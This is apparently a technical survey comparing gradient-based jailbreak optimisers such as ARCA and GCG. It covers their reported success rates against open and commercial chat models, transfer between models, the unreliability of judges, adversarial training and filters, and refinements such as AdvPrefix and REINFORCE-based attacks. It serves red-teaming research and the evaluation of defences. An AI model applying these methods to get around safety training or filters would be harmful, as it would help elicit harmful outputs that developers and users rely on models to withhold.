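| Rank in the shortlist | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
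|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Suppose the program can compute three exact scores per step. If it has already chosen position 1, it tests the three swaps in that column, all of which raise the loss because the current token is a good one. According to its pseudocode, ARCA would still make the least harmful swap and end the step with a loss of 4.3. The best swap in the table is in position 3 and would reduce the loss to 2.5, but ARCA would not consider that position until two updates later.

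GCG tests three of the nine swaps, drawn at random. If the three are different, the batch includes the best swap one time in three, the same as choosing a random position and testing every swap there. But GCG is much more likely to find a swap that lowers the loss, because 83 of the 84 possible batches contain at least one, while a random position does only two times in three. The average loss after the step is 3.12 with GCG and 3.50 with a random position. GCG's advantage comes from the differences between positions, and it would shrink if good swaps were spread evenly over the suffix.

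Zou and colleagues report a much larger effect on Vicuna, where GCG produced 88 of 100 target strings and AutoPrompt produced 25. They gave both methods the same shortlist and batch sizes, but the comparison may not have been equal. AutoPrompt has only one position to change and 256 tokens on its shortlist, so it has 256 different swaps to test, and at least half of a batch of 512 would be repeats. GCG draws from 5,120 swaps, and an average batch of 512 contains about 487 different ones. Some of GCG's lead could therefore come from testing nearly twice as many distinct candidates. A fairer test would give AutoPrompt a longer shortlist.

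A method can search all positions without drawing candidates at random. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) divides a budget of $n$ exact scores equally among $m$ positions and tests the top $n/m$ tokens at each. In the example, it would test the first row of the table and find the best swap immediately. If no candidate lowers the loss, the method leaves the text unchanged and tests the next $n/m$ tokens at each position in the following step. The method is designed to write a passage that a search system will return once someone has planted it in a collection of documents. According to *TROPT*, research on such attacks mostly still uses weaker optimisers than research on chat models, although the optimisation problem is identical.

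Another option is to favour positions where the gradient is large. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) does this for a harmless purpose, making ordinary texts harder to translate. It starts from a real text instead of random tokens to keep the result close to fluent, and draws each position with a probability proportional to the size of its gradient. It also builds one shortlist for the whole text, made up of the 200 position-token pairs with the largest gradient entries.

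GCG's separate shortlists let the program rank the candidates at each position by their gradient entries alone. The estimated change in the loss is the new token's gradient entry minus the current token's entry, and the current token is the same for all candidates at one position. With a shortlist shared across positions, the program must subtract the current token's entry before ranking, because that entry can differ between positions. For example, suppose the entries are −3 for the current token and −4 for the candidate at one position, and 1 and −2 at another. The estimated falls in the loss are 1 and 3, but a ranking by raw entries would put the −4 first and so prefer the smaller improvement.

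### An all-position version of ARCA

Averaging gradients and searching all positions are separate changes to AutoPrompt, so a program could do both. Zou and colleagues thought a version of ARCA that searched all positions would probably improve on GCG, but they kept to basic GCG for simplicity. There seems to be no published test of the combination.

Making both changes would take more computation than making either alone. ARCA computes its average for a position from copies of the text with random tokens in that position. These copies also give gradients at the other positions, but only at the current tokens there, so each position needs its own copies. Averaging at 20 positions with 32 random tokens each would take 640 copies, each with a forward and a backward pass. With 512 exact scores added, the total would be the equivalent of about 2,430 forward passes, nearly five times the computation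 of an ordinary GCG step. With 10 random tokens per position, as in the tests by Skapars and colleagues, it would be about twice that of GCG. Putting random tokens in all 20 positions of every copy would take less computation, but the gradients would then describe swaps in a random suffix instead of the current one.

Averaging may also help GCG less than it helped ARCA. In 2023, ARCA's shortlist held 32 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, while GCG's held 256 of 32,000. Relative to the vocabulary, GCG's shortlist is about 13 times as long, so a useful token can make the list with a much worse estimate. It is not obvious that averaging would improve the ranking enough to justify the extra passes.

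For joint optimisation, it looks more promising to keep ARCA's exact autoregressive term, drop its averaging, and let swaps in the prompt and the output compete in one batch. A single forward pass over the prompt and output gives the next-token probabilities at every output position, which provide the exact term for the whole output. One backward pass gives the rest of the estimate for all prompt and output tokens, so each step would take almost the same compute as a step of GCG. This method would lose whatever averaging contributes, but the exact term is probably the part of ARCA that matters most when the output is being optimised too.

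### How much the gradient contributes

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the gradient in step 1 of GCG with an estimate and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The model computes a vector for each token at every layer, and a linear formula turns the vectors from an intermediate layer into the estimate, so no backward pass is necessary. The researchers fitted the formula to true gradients for 16,640 suffixes, which they took from GCG runs on 80 requests and from random one-token variations.

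GCG worked about as well with predicted gradients as with true ones. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, its success rate against Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024, was 49.4% with true gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones. Against Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so these small differences mean little. Against Qwen3-4B, a newer model, both versions succeeded on about 5% of requests, too few to tell them apart.

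The same paper reports attacks that changed the embeddings directly, where the gradient alone determined each move and there were no exact scores to correct a bad estimate. With ten moves, success on Qwen2.5-3B fell from 72.1% with true gradients to 18.7% with predicted ones. GCG can tolerate a rough gradient because it discards most of the swaps chosen from the gradient.

The predicted gradients still carry information from the true ones, so this does not mean that GCG would do as well with no gradient at all. The researchers also tried random suffixes, which succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench requests with Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% with Llama-2-7B. But the paper points out that these suffixes were not found by search, so the gap of about 45 points on Qwen2.5-3B reflects exact scoring and repeated selection as well as the gradient.

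Random swaps with exact scoring make a better control. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) describes one such method, Greedy Random Search, a deliberately simple baseline that uses no gradients. It visits the positions in a fixed order, tests a batch of random tokens at each, and changes the text only if the loss falls. If it finds a prompt for some behaviour, such prompts must be easy to find, and a successful GCG attack on the same behaviour is little evidence that gradients help.

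How much a gradient helps should depend on how rare good swaps are. If one swap in 100 lowers the loss, a random batch of 512 will include at least one such swap more than 99% of the time, so a gradient-based shortlist can help only by finding a larger improvement. A random batch will include one only about 5% of the time if the rate is one in 10,000, and most steps will fail to lower the loss. Improvements probably become rarer as a search proceeds, so gradients should matter more later in a run. The test of predicted gradients stopped after 25 steps, compared with 500 in the original GCG experiments, and may have missed the stage when their errors would do the most harm.

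The time saved by prediction is also uncertain. The paper reports 1.5 to 3 times as many completed attacks per second, which is possible only if the backward pass took between a third and two thirds of the running time. By the count of passes in the table, it should take less than 1% of a step with 512 candidates, and Zou and colleagues say that forward passes take up by far the most computation. The speed-up may therefore depend on the batch size, the hardware or how the program runs its passes. In an ordinary GCG step, computing fewer exact scores would save far more time than removing the gradient.

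## Tests of both methods on aligned chat models

In the 2023 tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J, ARCA controlled the prompt right up to the start of the output. A chatbot user cannot do this, because the chat template adds tokens after the user's message. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023), which appeared a month before GCG, tested ARCA and GBDA under this restriction.

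### ARCA inside a chat template

Carlini and colleagues took harmless exchanges from Open Assistant, a public dataset of assistant conversations, and cut each off after a random number of turns. They paired these with toxic phrases of one to three tokens from the set that Jones and colleagues used. Each attack could add up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question, but could not change the marker that opens the assistant's turn. An attack succeeded if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

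The attacks targeted GPT-2 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA. One version was trained to chat but not aligned, and the other, Vicuna, had further training to prevent toxic replies.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

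The chat template makes the task harder because it separates the attacker's tokens from the reply. Without the template, a prompt can stop mid-phrase and leave the model to finish it, as when GPT-2 completed "sow" with "the seeds". A chat model starts a new message after the template's marker, so the prompt has to influence what a different speaker will say. Distance also seems to matter, since ARCA's success rate on LLaMA fell from 61% to 2% when its tokens came before the question instead of after it.

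Carlini and colleagues expected lower success rates than in the original tests, where by their account ARCA succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-2 with control of the whole prompt. Their own GPT-2 success rates were higher. The original tests used prompts of only two to eight tokens, and the model had to produce the exact comment immediately afterwards. The later tests allowed 30 tokens and accepted a match anywhere in the reply, which probably helped ARCA more than the template hurt it. Measuring the template's effect would require running the same attack with and without the markers.

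The effect of alignment is also hard to isolate. When the tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded far more often on LLaMA than on Vicuna, which suggests that Vicuna's extra training helped it resist the attack. But ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna when the tokens came before the question, and alignment can't explain its failures on LLaMA, which had no alignment training.

Carlini and colleagues fixed all these target phrases in advance, so their experiment did not test joint search. An auditor who would accept any toxic reply could have let ARCA choose the output as well as the prompt.

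### Cases with a known solution

ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna could mean that the model was robust or that the attack was weak. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that were certain to have a solution.

Carlini and colleagues put short token sequences in front of passages from Wikipedia and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. They tried every possible sequence or, if there were too many, a random million. For some passages, the continuation hardly ever changed. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always produces "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", it will probably close the bracket instead. The researchers kept passages with rare exceptions like this and made the least likely output the target, setting its probability at one in a million. The brute-force search had already found a sequence that produced each target, so any attack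 that failed had missed a sequence known to work.

The cases gave the attacker 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Because the success rates were low, Carlini and colleagues also let the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed. The table gives averages over eight sets of cases.

| Tokens available to the attack | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
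| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA therefore missed 89% of the cases at the original length and 69% with ten times as many tokens. It is still useful, because if one sequence in a million works, a person would need about 118,000 random draws for an 11% chance of success.

Carlini and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-2, because brute force takes so much computation, and the targets were harmless. It shows that ARCA often misses prompts that exist, but not that it missed any on Vicuna. Their evidence that it did was indirect and came from attacks on chat models that accept images. By changing the pixels, they could always make these models produce the chosen toxic text. An image enters the language model as a series of vectors that don't have to match any token, so this proves only that some vectors produce the output. They conjectured that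 a stronger search could find text that did the same.

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. If there is initially a 50% chance that an adversarial prompt exists, and ARCA would find an existing one 11% of the time, it would take about 25 independent failures to lower that chance to 5%. Even 25 failures on one model would not be enough, because the same weakness in the optimiser affects every run, so the runs are not independent.

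### GCG on Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published results that supported the conjecture. They tested Vicuna-7B and Meta's aligned chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on exact harmful strings, which averaged 16 tokens, and on harmful requests. For the requests, people sometimes had to judge whether a reply counted as a success. PEZ, like GBDA, uses continuous optimisation.

| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna | Exact strings, Llama-2 | Single requests, Vicuna | Single requests, Llama-2 |
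|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 55% for GCG on the Llama-2 strings, while its table gives 57%.)

The choice of optimiser mattered most when the goal was to produce exact strings. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt produced only a quarter of these strings but got harmful replies to 95% of the requests, almost as many as GCG. Tests on a model that is easy to attack therefore can't show which of two optimisers is better. On Llama-2, GCG's success rate on single requests was 11 points higher, but with about 100 requests per method, that gap could be due to chance. Zou and colleagues say GCG succeeded there on "a vast majority of instances", which overstates a success rate of 56%.

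They also searched for one suffix that worked on 25 requests at once. On Llama-2, this suffix succeeded on 88% of those requests and 84% of new ones. It did better than suffixes made for individual requests, which is odd because a shared suffix has to satisfy more conditions. The shared search's extra computation per candidate can't fully explain this, because AutoPrompt's success rate fell from 45% to 36% when it also switched to a shared search.

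### Transfer to commercial models

Zou and colleagues then tried their suffixes on commercial models whose weights they didn't have. They optimised the suffixes on Vicuna, and in one case also on Guanaco, another open chat model, and tested them on 388 new requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
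| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of three suffixes, or all three joined together, worked. This is a fair estimate of the success rate for an attacker with four attempts, but it overstates how well any one suffix transfers. Zou and colleagues also scored PaLM 2 more leniently than the other models, checking several replies to each prompt and counting a success if any was harmful.

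Differences between the columns may not reflect robustness either. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks on image recognition models transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. Zou and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the high rates on GPT-3.5. They add that a content filter in Claude's chat interface may have blocked some attacks before they reached the model.

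Some of the affected models became resistant to these suffixes soon after publication. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that outsiders can't tell whether the models themselves improved or the companies added filters or other measures around them.

### Why these results do not rank ARCA and GCG

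It is tempting to compare ARCA's 8% on Vicuna with GCG's 88%, but the tests differed in almost every respect.

| | ARCA, Carlini and colleagues | GCG, exact strings, Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A toxic phrase of 1 to 3 tokens | A string of 3 to 44 tokens |
| What the search controls | Up to 30 tokens next to a fixed question, after a harmless conversation | The whole user message, 20 tokens long |
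| Success | The phrase appears anywhere in the reply | The model outputs the exact string |
| Models | GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna | Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat |

The two studies also used different amounts of computation. Shorter targets, more tokens and a looser test should all have helped ARCA, but the fixed conversation made its task harder.

AutoPrompt's results suggest that the test conditions had a large effect. When the output is fixed, ARCA is AutoPrompt with averaged gradients, and it beat AutoPrompt on GPT-2 and GPT-J. But on Vicuna, AutoPrompt produced 25% of the long strings, while ARCA produced only 8% of much shorter targets. Averaging is unlikely to have made ARCA that much worse, so most of the difference must come from the test conditions, including how many candidates each search could try.

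Skapars and colleagues later compared GCG and ARCA at recovering prompts, though on a model with neither alignment training nor a chat template. With the same objective and similar computing time, GCG recovered 11.8% of the prompts exactly and ARCA 10.1%. When the search had access only to the output text, and not to the model's next-token scores, the rates were 1.7% and 1.6%. GCG also put more individual tokens in the right place, 29.1% against 15.9%, so it often got closer when it failed. Skapars and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which GCG did better than ARCA at finding hidden triggers planted in a model.

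The comparison of 14 methods in *TROPT* is more useful here because it included both ARCA and GCG and used newer aligned models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of Google's Gemma models). Its discussion ranks PAL and MAC, two variants of GCG, at the top and HotFlip, GBDA, PEZ and the beam-search methods at the bottom. ARCA therefore falls somewhere in between, but the discussion does not compare it with GCG.

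A fair test would use the same aligned models, chat template, targets and editable positions for both methods. It would limit total computation instead of the number of steps, since a GCG step takes about four times as much computation as an ARCA step at their 2023 settings. Researchers would tune both methods equally on targets not used in the test, run each from several random starts and apply the same success criterion. Some cases should have a known solution, so that a failure can't be explained by there being no solution to find.

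None of the studies described here has tried joint search on an aligned chat model. It needs a separate test because fixing the target removes ARCA's main advantage. For example, both methods could search for English prompts that get a French reply from a chat model told to answer in English. ARCA would choose the output as part of its search, while GCG would need a list of possible French openings, and making that list would count towards its computation.

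### The position of the adversarial tokens

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five open chat models with 100 requests from Zou and colleagues' benchmark. They optimised the adversarial tokens either as a suffix after the request or as a prefix before it, then tested each optimised string in both positions. The "either position" columns count a success if at least one placement worked.

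| Model | Suffix | Suffix, either position | Prefix | Prefix, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 11% | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 46% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 94% | 71% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 41% | 35% | 36% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 97% | 83% | 99% |

Neither position was better on every model. On Qwen2.5, prefixes achieved 60% and suffixes 45%, so a developer who tested only suffixes would have underestimated the model's vulnerability. These prefixes worked much better than ARCA's tokens did when placed before the question on LLaMA, though the ARCA test also included a conversation and used a different kind of target.

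Position had its largest effect on transfer. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 succeeded on Vicuna 24% of the time in their original position and 73% of the time when success in either position counted. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that tests with a single position underestimate the risk. This is true for an attacker who can try both positions, but the higher figure also reflects a second attempt, which can never lower the success rate. A comparison with two different suffixes, both tried in the usual position, would show how much of the gain comes from moving the tokens and how much from the second attempt.

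Transfer also depended heavily on the target model. Adversarial tokens from the other four models almost never worked on Llama-2, with rates of 0% or 1% even when success in either position counted.

### How token-level attacks fare on newer models

GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat varied between tests. It was 56% in the original study and 40% in *Beyond Suffixes*, although both drew their requests from the same benchmark. It was 17% in the gradient-prediction tests, which used other requests and stopped after 25 steps.

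Attacks can succeed much less often on newer models. In the same gradient-prediction tests, GCG succeeded on only about 5% of requests to Qwen3-4B. But a low rate for GCG is weak evidence that a model would resist other attacks. Schwinn and colleagues observe that people who write jailbreaks by hand still outperform automated attacks. They also cite a 2024 study that reached a success rate of almost 100% by combining handwritten prompts with optimisation.

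*TROPT* tested how much handwritten templates and optimised tokens each contribute when combined. On Gemma 3, the highest success rates, all above 60%, came from adding optimised tokens to a published handwritten template. Most of this success was due to the template, so an evaluation that reports only the combined rate would overstate the optimiser's contribution.

The gradient's contribution is also in doubt. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) compared GCG with a gradient-free greedy search, giving both the same starting point, number of steps and number of candidates. GCG did not do significantly better. *TROPT* similarly found that its best gradient-free method ranked level with GCG.

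All these white-box tests used models with published weights. They don't measure whether the attacks transfer to the strongest commercial models of 2026.

### How judges change the success rate

Searching a reply for listed words or phrases can mislead even when the target is one toxic phrase. Carlini and colleagues found fewer than ten replies in which the model produced the phrase but then said it was joking or called the language inappropriate. Their program counted these as successes.

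Most later studies ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues cite research in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing. They add that many judges are commercial models that can change over time, so a later study may not be able to repeat the measurement. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used its own classifier to rejudge the published outputs of a related suffix attack, and found a substantially lower success rate than the original paper had reported. It attributes the difference to the choice of judge.

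Errors by the judge matter most when real successes are rare. Let $s$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

$$st + (1 - s)u.$$

Suppose the judge correctly labels 95% of real successes but also labels 10% of failures as successes. An attack with a true success rate of 80% would then have a measured rate of 78%. At a true rate of 5%, the measured rate would be about 14%, almost three times the true rate. At a true rate of 10%, it would be 18.5%, so this attack would appear only 1.3 times as successful as the 5% attack instead of twice as successful. Such a judge is therefore less reliable for comparing attacks on more robust models, where true success rates are low.

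### The case for simpler tests

Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should assess how well an algorithm optimises separately from whether the resulting text is harmful. A study can test optimisation without a judge by measuring how much an attack raises the probability of a fixed target, which may be harmless. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a hidden trigger. As in the brute-force test, the researchers would know that a solution existed.

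Such cases are useful because an older check from image recognition doesn't work for language models. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always succeed by replacing it with a different one, so if a defence seems to survive this, its evaluation must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues explain that automated attacks often can't break language models even with no limit on the prompt.

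There is some evidence that simple tests predict the results of realistic ones. In *TROPT*, the ranking of optimisers by loss had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by how harmful the replies were. This supports using loss to compare optimisers, but not to estimate how often an attack will produce harm.

Schwinn and colleagues themselves discuss the objection that progress on a simplified problem may not make real systems safer. Attackers face a combination of model, filters and monitoring, and they can use approaches that a narrow test leaves out. People have broken leading models with simple rewordings that automated searches had not found. Simple tests are therefore better for choosing an attack algorithm than for judging whether a product is safe.

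### Adversarial training and filters

A developer can respond to these attacks by training the model on adversarial prompts or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Zou and colleagues note that image-recognition developers almost never use adversarial training. It takes a lot of computation, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and protects only against the kinds of attack it was designed for.

*May I have your Attention?* reports that ordinary GCG does not break SecAlign, an adversarial training method that makes models more resistant to prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for someone else. The paper's own attack on defences like SecAlign uses knowledge of the model's architecture.

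*Claudini* (2026) tested attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model based on Llama 3.3 and adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. The researchers had AI coding agents write new attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 published ones. The agents developed the algorithms on three smaller models, trying to make each model produce ten random tokens. The researchers then used 50 new prompt-injection cases in which the attack had to make Meta-SecAlign output one fixed word. The best published method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning. The best new algorithm succeeded every time, although the agents had never optimised it for this model or task.

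Most of the new algorithms recombined parts of old ones. On one of the smaller models, an agent that started with only GCG reached a loss of 2.12, while one that started with the whole library reached 0.12. A developer who had tested only the published methods would have concluded that the model resisted at least 18% of attacks, although the parts of a much stronger attack already existed. The success of algorithms developed on random tokens also supports using simple tests.

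Filters may work better for text than they did for images. Schwinn and colleagues report that early detectors for manipulated images were largely ineffective, but classifiers for harmful requests and replies have worked well. A text classifier can use the meaning of the request and the reply, which an attacker has to preserve to get a useful answer. A filter can also reject text that is very hard to predict, as many GCG suffixes are. Success against ordinary GCG does not show that such a filter would catch prompts optimised for readability, for example with the perplexity term that Jones and colleagues added to ARCA.

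For this reason, researchers recommend adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Adaptive attacks broke more than 50 published defences in earlier research on adversarial robustness. Schwinn and colleagues doubted in 2025 that defences for language models would get the same scrutiny, because attacking large models takes so much computation and human effort. *Claudini* argues that automated research by agents should now be the minimum test for a new defence. Agents can save much of the human effort, but the computation still costs money, and a defence that withstands the attacks they try may still fail against others.

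## Attacks that adapt the target output

GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a chosen opening. Whether this produces the behaviour the attacker wants depends on the model, which may rarely start replies that way or may give the opening and then refuse. Several later methods therefore fit the target to the model or change it during the search. Only some of them jointly optimise the prompt and output in ARCA's sense.

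### A low loss and a harmless reply

The auditor in the earlier example wants a soup recipe in French from an English-only chat model, and the target is the same French opening. Suppose the search compares two prompts, with these invented probabilities.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target opening | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Target loss | 0.51 | 3.00 |
| Probability of a French recipe after that opening | 0.05 | 0.70 |
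| Probability of a French recipe after any other opening | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Probability of a French recipe overall | 0.038 | 0.605 |

GCG would keep prompt A because A's loss is far lower, although B is about 16 times as likely to produce the recipe. Optimising A further would hardly help, because even if the model were certain to produce the opening, it would go on to give a French recipe only 5% of the time. An evaluation that stopped at A would report a failure rate of about 4%, even though a prompt with a rate of 60% exists.

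Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, report that GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, but the model then finished the reply harmlessly.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) report in *AdvPrefix* that the problem is common. They ran 800 GCG attacks with the usual affirmative opening on four chat models and labelled the replies by hand. Prompts with a lower final loss led to fewer outright refusals, but more than 80% of them still failed. Some replies stopped after the opening, and others turned the request into a parody or changed the subject. To rule out a weak optimiser as the cause, they also wrote the opening directly into the model's reply, which reduces the loss to zero without any search. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher.

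The opening can also be needlessly hard to produce. Llama-3 often starts a reply with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues changed the target accordingly, GCG reached a lower loss. (Their main text says that success rates rose too, while the caption of the plot says that they stayed the same or improved slightly.)

Testing with a fixed target opening can make a model look safer than it is. It also gives developers a misleading way to improve their scores, because a model trained to switch to a refusal after that opening may still comply after others. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some newer models were trained this way.

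### Choosing the opening before the search

AdvPrefix keeps GCG's objective and replaces the opening. Other language models, which lack refusal training, supply candidate openings for each request. The program then scores each candidate $o$ on how often the tested model complies after it and on how likely the model is to produce it:

$$20 \log a(o) + \log p(o \mid x_0).$$

Here $x_0$ is the prompt before optimisation, and $a(o)$ is the share of sampled continuations that a judge model counts as full compliance. Zhu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per candidate. The two terms tend to conflict because a longer opening makes full compliance more likely but is itself less probable.

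Dividing the score by 20 leaves the ranking unchanged and gives ARCA's relaxed objective with $\phi = \log a(o)$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and the prompt fixed at $x_0$. The small $\lambda$ gives compliance a large weight, so an opening with twice the compliance rate of another scores the same if it is about a million ($2^{20}$) times less probable.

The program can also pass several openings to GCG at once, with the loss

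$$-\log \sum_j p(o_j \mid x).$$

Because the sum is inside the logarithm, a prompt gets a low loss if any one of the openings is likely. Adding up a separate loss for each opening would require all of them to be likely, which is impossible for openings that exclude one another. The gradient of this loss weights each opening by its share of the total probability. If two openings have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the first gets three quarters of the weight, and the weights can change as the prompt changes.

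The program selects the output tokens from a finite list before the prompt search begins and cannot change them afterwards, so this is not joint optimisation in the strict sense. With several openings, the program can shift emphasis between them but cannot add new ones.

The table gives success rates for GCG on 50 requests from Zou and colleagues' benchmark, averaged over four runs of 1,000 steps.

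| Model | Usual opening, 20-token suffix | One selected, 20 | Four selected, 20 | Usual opening, 40-token suffix | Four selected, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 55% | 54% | 16% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 45% | 60% | 17% | 61% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 42% | 40% | 10% | 53% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing one good opening. Using four made a clear difference only on Llama-3.1. The longer suffix gives the optimiser more freedom, but a stronger search is of little use when its objective targets the wrong replies. With the usual opening, the longer suffix barely changed the results on the three newer models, while with selected openings it raised success on Llama-3 and Gemma-2 by 13 to 16 points.

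The paper's main result, a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, comes from a different test in which GCG wrote the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. Selected openings also helped AutoDAN, an attack that writes more readable prompts, raising its success rate on Llama-3 from 5% to 78%.

### Replacing the target with an expected reward

Geisler and colleagues remove the target string from the objective. A judge gives each reply $y$ a reward $R(y)$ between 0 and 1, and the search maximises the average reward over the replies that the model might give:

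$$J(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

If the judge is well calibrated, so that $R(y)$ is the probability that $y$ shows the behaviour, then $J(x)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ produces the behaviour. In the recipe example, $J(x)$ would be higher for prompt B, as it should be.

A program cannot add up all possible replies, and it cannot differentiate through the step in which the model picks a token. REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm from reinforcement learning, avoids both problems. Only $p(y \mid x)$ depends on the prompt, since Geisler and colleagues judge each reply against the original request. Therefore

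$$\nabla J(x) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla p(y \mid x).$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the model's own replies:

$$\nabla J(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

The program can now sample $K$ replies, multiply each one's log-probability gradient by its reward, and average the results. Reinforcement learning normally uses such a gradient to change a model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and GCG uses the gradient to shortlist prompt tokens.

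With few samples the estimate is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the rewards reduces the noise and leaves the average unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[b\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

For each reply, Geisler and colleagues start from a baseline equal to the mean reward of the other replies:

$$\nabla J(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big(R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\Big) \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x).$$

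Suppose three replies to the soup request receive rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for being in French. Their weights are then 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The gradient favours prompt tokens that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely.

If all three rewards are zero, so are all the weights, and the search gets no signal. Geisler and colleagues partly address this by adding an imaginary extra reply with a reward of 0.1 to the baseline, which pushes the search away from the replies when all of them fail. Each step also uses up to four replies: one random sample, the greedy completion, a seed reply that begins with the usual fixed opening, and the most likely successful reply found so far. They give the seed's opening a reward of at least 0.5 whatever the judge's score, so the old target still influences the search. These choices bias the estimate, and Geisler and colleagues do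 not correct for the bias.

The extra replies affected the success rate more than the random reply did. On Llama 3 8B, GCG with the fixed opening succeeded on 35% of requests. Adding a random reply and lengthening the seed left the rate between 34% and 36%. Adding the best successful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy completion raised it to 73%.

The judge only scores finished text, so the method doesn't need the judge's gradients or a particular kind of judge. Geisler and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 attack by Wichers, Denison and Beirami, which uses the Gumbel-softmax to create a continuous approximation of the reply, so that it can differentiate through both the model and the judge.

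### Scored replies and searched outputs

The reward $R$ plays the part of ARCA's $\phi$, but no $\lambda$ is necessary because the model's probabilities already weight the replies. The two objectives are closely related. Every term in $J(x)$ is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. For any output $o$ with a positive reward,

$$\log J(x) \geq \log R(o) + \log p(o \mid x).$$

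The right-hand side is ARCA's relaxed objective with $\phi = \log R$ and $\lambda = 1$. With these settings, a joint search raises a lower bound on the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour. The bound is loose when the behaviour can take many forms. If a thousand French replies each have a probability of 0.0005, the model answers in French half the time, but the bound from any single reply is only 0.0005.

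The reward method changes which whole replies it targets as the search proceeds, but it does not search over outputs in the strict sense. The model writes the replies, the judge scores them, and the program never edits a token to improve a score. In one run on Llama 3, a random reply first showed the behaviour at step 7 and became a new target, and the greedy completion showed it at step 17. The seed became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, because the search no longer needed it. ARCA can put English tokens in the output before the model would produce them, whereas this search needs a successful reply, either from the model or supplied as a seed.

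Geisler and colleagues tested the objective on 200 requests from HarmBench, with one attempt per request. They used GCG, with a 20-token suffix and 500 steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD optimises mixtures of tokens, as GBDA does, and repeatedly pushes them back towards real tokens.

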